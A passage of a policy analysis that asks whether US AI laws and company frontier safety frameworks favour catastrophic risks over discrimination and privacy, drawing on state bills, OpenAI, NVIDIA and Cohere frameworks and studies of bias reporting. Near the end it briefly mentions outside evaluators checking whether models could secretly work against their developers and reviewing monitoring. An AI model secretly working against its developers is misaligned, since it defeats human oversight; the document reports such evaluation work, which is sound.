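Several members of Congress also used everyday harms to argue against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk. They said it was "skewed" towards extreme misuse and hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. The Nation (2024) replied that California had introduced more than 50 AI bills that year, many about those harms, and that a law doesn't have to address everything. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the bill's author, Scott Wiener, calling the argument "bad-faith whataboutism", and concludes that the argument worked.

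That conclusion goes too far. According to Kiowa County Press, Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill would apply strict standards even to basic functions of large models, that smaller models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill might hold back innovation. None of these objections concerned discrimination. The letter from Congress may have helped make a veto politically safe, but Newsom's stated reasons have more to do with the technology industry than with competition between harms.

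Colorado is the best test of whether a broad discrimination law lost out to concern about catastrophic risk. Its AI Act of 2024 was the first state law to require companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI in important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation. In August 2025, after businesses complained about the cost, legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026. The dispute over what should replace it continued into 2026.

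Colorado came under pressure over compliance costs and, later, diversity. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws and singled out Colorado's, arguing that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. Colorado's 2024 act let companies defend themselves by showing that they followed NIST's framework, so removing passages on fairness from the framework could have weakened the state's protection as well. Colorado had no frontier AI law competing for legislators' time.

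### Do lawmakers pass catastrophe bills and neglect common harms?

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review published a claim that lawmakers pass industry-backed bills about catastrophic risk while neglecting harms that are more common. Both parts of the claim can be checked against state legislative records.

The label "industry-backed" is at best half right. Technology companies and trade groups opposed the bills in both California and New York, Kiowa County Press reports, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how lobbying had already weakened the law and removed provisions on safety and liability. A company may prefer no law but support a mild one once some law looks certain, so it can sincerely oppose a draft and later support the final version.

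Industry support also depends on how strict a bill is. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI warned of confusion over a Massachusetts proposal for the strictest state safeguards in the country. Companies appear to favour rules they can already meet, and a rule about publishing a safety framework is easier to meet for a laboratory that has one. This supports the suspicion that industry shapes frontier laws, but it doesn't show that these laws took the place of others.

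The number of laws contradicts the claim of neglect. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on subjects that include deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, if both are counted, make up little more than 1% of those laws. In 2026, legislators had over 1,500 bills before them. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) lists frontier models as one of several main subjects of American regulation, alongside companion chatbots, mental health and "consequential decisions" such as hiring.

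Counting laws gives a bill that creates a study committee the same weight as a ban. Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a newsletter on AI policy, considers the vast majority of the 2025 bills harmless because they did things like create committees or penalise people who share AI-generated child abuse images. It describes far more substantial bills in 2026, on liability, pricing by algorithm, companion chatbots and child safety. These bills are further evidence that legislators are not neglecting everyday harms in general, but bias and privacy, the main everyday harms in this dispute, are not the most prominent topics among them. If bias and privacy have lost attention in state legislatures, they have more likely lost it to child safety and chatbots than to extinction risk, much as in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues.

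A better test would be to code every law by the risk it addresses. Georgetown University's AGORA collection does part of this by tagging AI laws, regulations and standards by subject, including the harms they are meant to reduce. To use it to test the distraction claim, a researcher would have to separate binding duties from reports and committees, record how many companies each law covers, and check whether states that took up frontier bills then passed fewer laws on bias than similar states that didn't. The four states in the table can't settle the claim, but they do show that the same legislature can pass both kinds of law. Large, wealthy states with many full-time politicians may find this easier than others.

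Congress has done little about either agenda. Its main success, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, addresses an everyday harm by making it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without consent. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Ed Markey's office sets out his proposals on civil rights, children's privacy and health care. None of these has become law, and neither has any bill on frontier AI. In late September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

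Interest in frontier AI is still growing in Congress. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, attributes this to fears, after that summer's security incidents, that developers were losing control of their models. This interest could bring the two agendas into more direct conflict than ever before. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would apply the states' approach to frontier models nationally and, in return, block some state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq reports that the draft would leave much state law intact. A ban on firing decisions made solely by AI, for example, governs how employers use AI rather than its development. But the White House wants to block state AI regulation much more broadly. If Congress agreed to that in exchange for a frontier law, workers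 in Illinois could lose their protection against biased hiring software in the same vote that created the first federal rules on catastrophic risk.

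## What AI companies test for and set limits on

The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 both rely on safety frameworks in which developers set many of their own limits. These frameworks therefore help determine which harms can hold back a new model. Most companies have set limits for weapons and cyberattacks, but hardly any have set them for discrimination or loss of privacy.

### How a frontier safety framework works

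A frontier safety framework is an AI company's set of if-then rules. The company names a danger and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse. It then tests its models for that ability and commits to a safeguard or a halt if a model reaches the threshold.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three dangers and sets two thresholds for each.

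| Danger | High threshold: the model… | Critical threshold: the model… |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important vulnerabilities by itself | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general instruction |
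| Self-improvement, which could make AI harder to control | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career assistant would | Fully automates AI research |

A model that reaches a High threshold needs stronger security against theft. For weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At a Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A committee of the board oversees the leaders, and nobody outside OpenAI has a veto.

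On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It based this on several days of internal tests and on experts' assessments (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework itself, and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A company that writes its own thresholds can also make them stricter or looser as its models approach them.

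Other companies' frameworks cover similar dangers. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the first three detailed frameworks, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that they covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and automated AI research. A later edition lists twelve companies with such policies. Silva and Oduro, drawing on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, write that most frameworks have no trigger for discrimination. Those frameworks would not require a company to act if its model worked much worse for Black users or repeated stereotypes at scale.

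### Would discrimination or privacy loss qualify?

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "New" means that nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.

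Discrimination most clearly fails the newness criterion, because the hospital algorithm was already biased before 2021. It would usually fail the last criterion too, because it builds up over many decisions and a developer can often correct the model, although a patient who missed treatment may not recover. Severity is harder to judge, because widely used health-care algorithms could plausibly contribute to thousands of grave injuries, but this would be difficult to prove.

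Loss of privacy comes closer to qualifying. The harm is often impossible to remedy, since nobody can make a published medical record secret again. The risk from a model that easily infers private facts from ordinary text may also count as new. But a threshold based on deaths, injuries and financial losses excludes most losses of privacy, however many people they affect.

OpenAI says it set its framework's threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. That work can include tests for bias and limits on how people use a model. The framework adds a rule, fixed in advance, about when a test result must stop a release.

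### What NVIDIA and Cohere commit to

Silva and Oduro name two exceptions, NVIDIA and Cohere. They write that at NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, discrimination at scale leads to a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee, and that Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The companies' own documents show that Cohere's rule is closer to a real trigger than NVIDIA's.

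NVIDIA's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) lists "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards of frontier models, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and persuasion and manipulation. The list does not include privacy or loss of control.

NVIDIA puts each product in one of five risk classes according to its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts. Frontier models fall into the highest class, where every product needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's own AI ethics committee. A frontier model would need this approval even if it treated everyone equally. A simple tool that ranks loan applicants would probably fall into the second-lowest class, where NVIDIA places financial services, and its engineers would only have to document their test results, however biased the tool was. NVIDIA stated in August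 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models.

NVIDIA scores individual hazards from 1 to 64 with a formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

A higher detectability score means the harm is harder to notice, and a higher predictability score means it is harder to foresee. Suppose the loan tool discriminates often (4), with permanent effects (2) that build up gradually (0.5), are hard to detect (1) and are spread evenly (1). Its score is 4 × 2.5 × 2 = 20. If the same harm happened all at once, speed of onset would count as 2 and the score would be 32. The formula gives slow harms less weight. It also has no term for the number of people harmed, so a tool that wrongly rejects ten applicants could score the same as one that wrongly rejects ten million.

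Simkin and colleagues suggest testing with BBQ and BOLD, two public sets of questions and prompts that researchers use to look for biased language. They do not state a result that would stop a release.

Cohere (2025) assesses risks based on how its customers use its models. For example, it rates both the likelihood and the severity of discrimination as high when a model summarises CVs for hiring managers. It considers help with writing malware unlikely, because employers usually control how staff use their systems. Cohere also notes that excessive caution can be discriminatory, for instance if a model refuses to summarise CVs more often when they are not in English. It mentions privacy violations mainly as a result of insecure code or malware.

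Before launch, Cohere requires a new model to show no significant regression in performance or safety from its released models. It names BOLD, a bias test, as one of the tests it runs and publishes. A clear increase in bias could therefore delay a release until Cohere had dealt with it. OpenAI's framework has no rule that would require such a delay.

The rule is still weak, because it compares a model only with its predecessors. If the last version favoured men's CVs, the next can favour them just as much without breaking the rule. Deteriorations too small to count as significant could also add up over successive versions.

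Cohere declined to set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. In February 2025 it argued that research on them was immature and that studies of biological risk did not properly compare language models with other sources of information, such as the internet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The study judged the frameworks as plans for managing catastrophic risk, so a company that concentrated on discrimination was unlikely to do well.

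### How often developers report tests for bias and privacy

Outside their frameworks, developers can report tests for everyday harms in a system card, the report that often comes with a new model. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and 2025. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly from outside evaluators, and interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models.

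They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects, including bias, privacy and sensitive content such as hate speech. A report got 0 if it did not mention an evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one only vaguely, 2 if it gave concrete results but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to interpret the results. Privacy here means tests of whether a model memorises or leaks personal information, not how the company handles its users' data.

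The yearly averages below are calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| January to September 2025 | 47 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Reporting on bias became less detailed after 2023. Reporting on privacy was poor throughout, so it could not decline much. A change in which companies released models could explain part of the decline in bias reporting, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early models, including Llama 1 and 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

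The decline may have ended. In the third quarter of 2025 the bias score rose to 1.1, its highest since early 2023, and the privacy score rose to 0.6. But only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few thorough reports could account for the rise.

Developers also differ widely:

| Developer | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Cohere | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
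| Meta | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Mistral | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

These scores measure how fully a company reports its tests. They do not show which model is least biased, how good the tests were, or what companies tested but did not publish. But Anthropic, which had the best-rated plan for catastrophic risk, reported less on bias and privacy than Cohere, which had the worst-rated plan. Two companies are too few to show that more of one kind of work leads to less of the other, and Cohere's customers also give it a commercial reason to care about bias in hiring.

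Outside evaluators scored much higher than developers, averaging 2.64 compared with 0.77. The method exaggerates this gap. Reuel and colleagues included developers' releases whether or not they covered bias, and those that didn't scored 0. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so researchers who never tested a model for bias were left out. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers from that search, which usually explain their methods. The comparison still shows that good tests for bias exist and that developers could report more of them.

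The study's main limitation for judging the distraction claim is that it did not score tests for catastrophic risk, so its data cannot show whether reporting on weapons and cyberattacks grew as reporting on bias shrank. Reuel and colleagues left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and METR because these dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. They also stopped collecting reports in October 2025, before the security incidents of 2026 and the system cards that followed. A useful comparison would score both kinds of test in the same system cards, including those for 2026 models.

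### What the developers gave as reasons

The interviews suggest why companies report little about bias. One person at a company told Reuel and colleagues that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The interviews took place in September 2025, after the American government turned against work on diversity and fairness. The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell a product, affect business results or are required by regulation.

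Another interviewee thought that companies focus on toxic content because it is more likely to embarrass them than bias or unequal performance. This fits the scores, in which sensitive content gets more attention than bias or privacy. If companies have done less bias testing because of other work, testing for offensive language is at least as plausible a cause as testing for weapons.

Some of the obstacles are technical. Interviewees complained about a shortage of good tests and of people to run them. Cohere (2025) observed that it is hard to pinpoint where bias enters a language model, since it can come from the design, the training data or how people use the model.

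The reasons Reuel and colleagues report do not include work on catastrophic risk taking the staff or the time. But ten interviews are a small sample, and someone who works on bias may not know how managers divided the budget. Competition is most likely shortly before a release. Staffing records could show whether it happens, but companies rarely publish them. The extra computing power OpenAI devoted to monitoring is weak evidence either way, because the company might otherwise have used it to train models or serve customers.

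### Should discrimination have a threshold?

Thresholds suit dangers that are sudden and irreversible. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, correcting the model afterwards will not undo the damage, so the developer has to decide whether the risk is acceptable before deploying the model. A developer can usually correct a biased model after discovering the problem, and people can keep using it in the meantime.

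Bias also depends on where people use a system. The hospital algorithm's bias came from its designers' choice of what it should predict, which no laboratory test of a general-purpose model could have revealed. A hospital or employer knows which decisions it is making and about whom, and it often has a legal duty not to discriminate. On this view, developers should focus on dangers that only they can prevent, and leave bias to existing law and the organisations that use their models.

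This is a good argument against halting a model over one bad bias score, but it does not justify leaving all the testing to users. A model that ranks women's CVs lower may do so for thousands of employers, each of which would have to discover the fault separately, and a small firm may have too few applicants to notice it. Only the developer can examine the training data or correct the model for everyone.

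Existing law has gaps too. *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025), a chart by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, classes a hiring tool that excludes candidates by birth year as unlawful. It lists a tool that selects candidates who live near the workplace, and so excludes people of colour, as unfair but typically legal, though this may vary between legal systems.

A threshold could also apply to a particular use instead of the whole model. In a hypothetical test, a developer gives its model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The model recommends interviews for 30% of the applicants with typically White names and 21% of those with typically Black names, a ratio of 0.7. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. The developer could promise not to let customers use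 the model to screen applicants until the ratio is above 0.8. Passing would not prove that the model was fair in a hospital, or even in hiring, since a company could train the model to do well on that test. Tests for weapons have the same weakness, but companies still set thresholds for them.

The main argument for such a threshold is that companies easily drop work that no rule requires. The decline in bias reporting supports this, as does the interviewee who linked the decline to politics. But companies also drop thresholds, so having one is not complete protection. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI once promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, then abandoned that rule in April 2025. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to the company's rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning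 and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list, but in May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers harmful manipulation. The framework explains how the company's practices fit new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). It probably covers manipulation because the subject is on the mandatory list in the EU's code of practice, while discrimination and privacy are not.

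Written thresholds make a retreat easier to see. When OpenAI changed its framework in 2025, Fortune reported that experts were divided within a day. Some praised the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, raised concerns. By contrast, it took a study of 186 releases to show that companies were reporting less about bias.

Outside pressure has since given some evaluators more access, but for other purposes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire after the security incidents of summer 2026. Depending on their task, the four firms can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring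 during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. None of these tasks is specifically about bias or privacy, although researchers studying either would benefit from the same access. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, so it could still invite those researchers.
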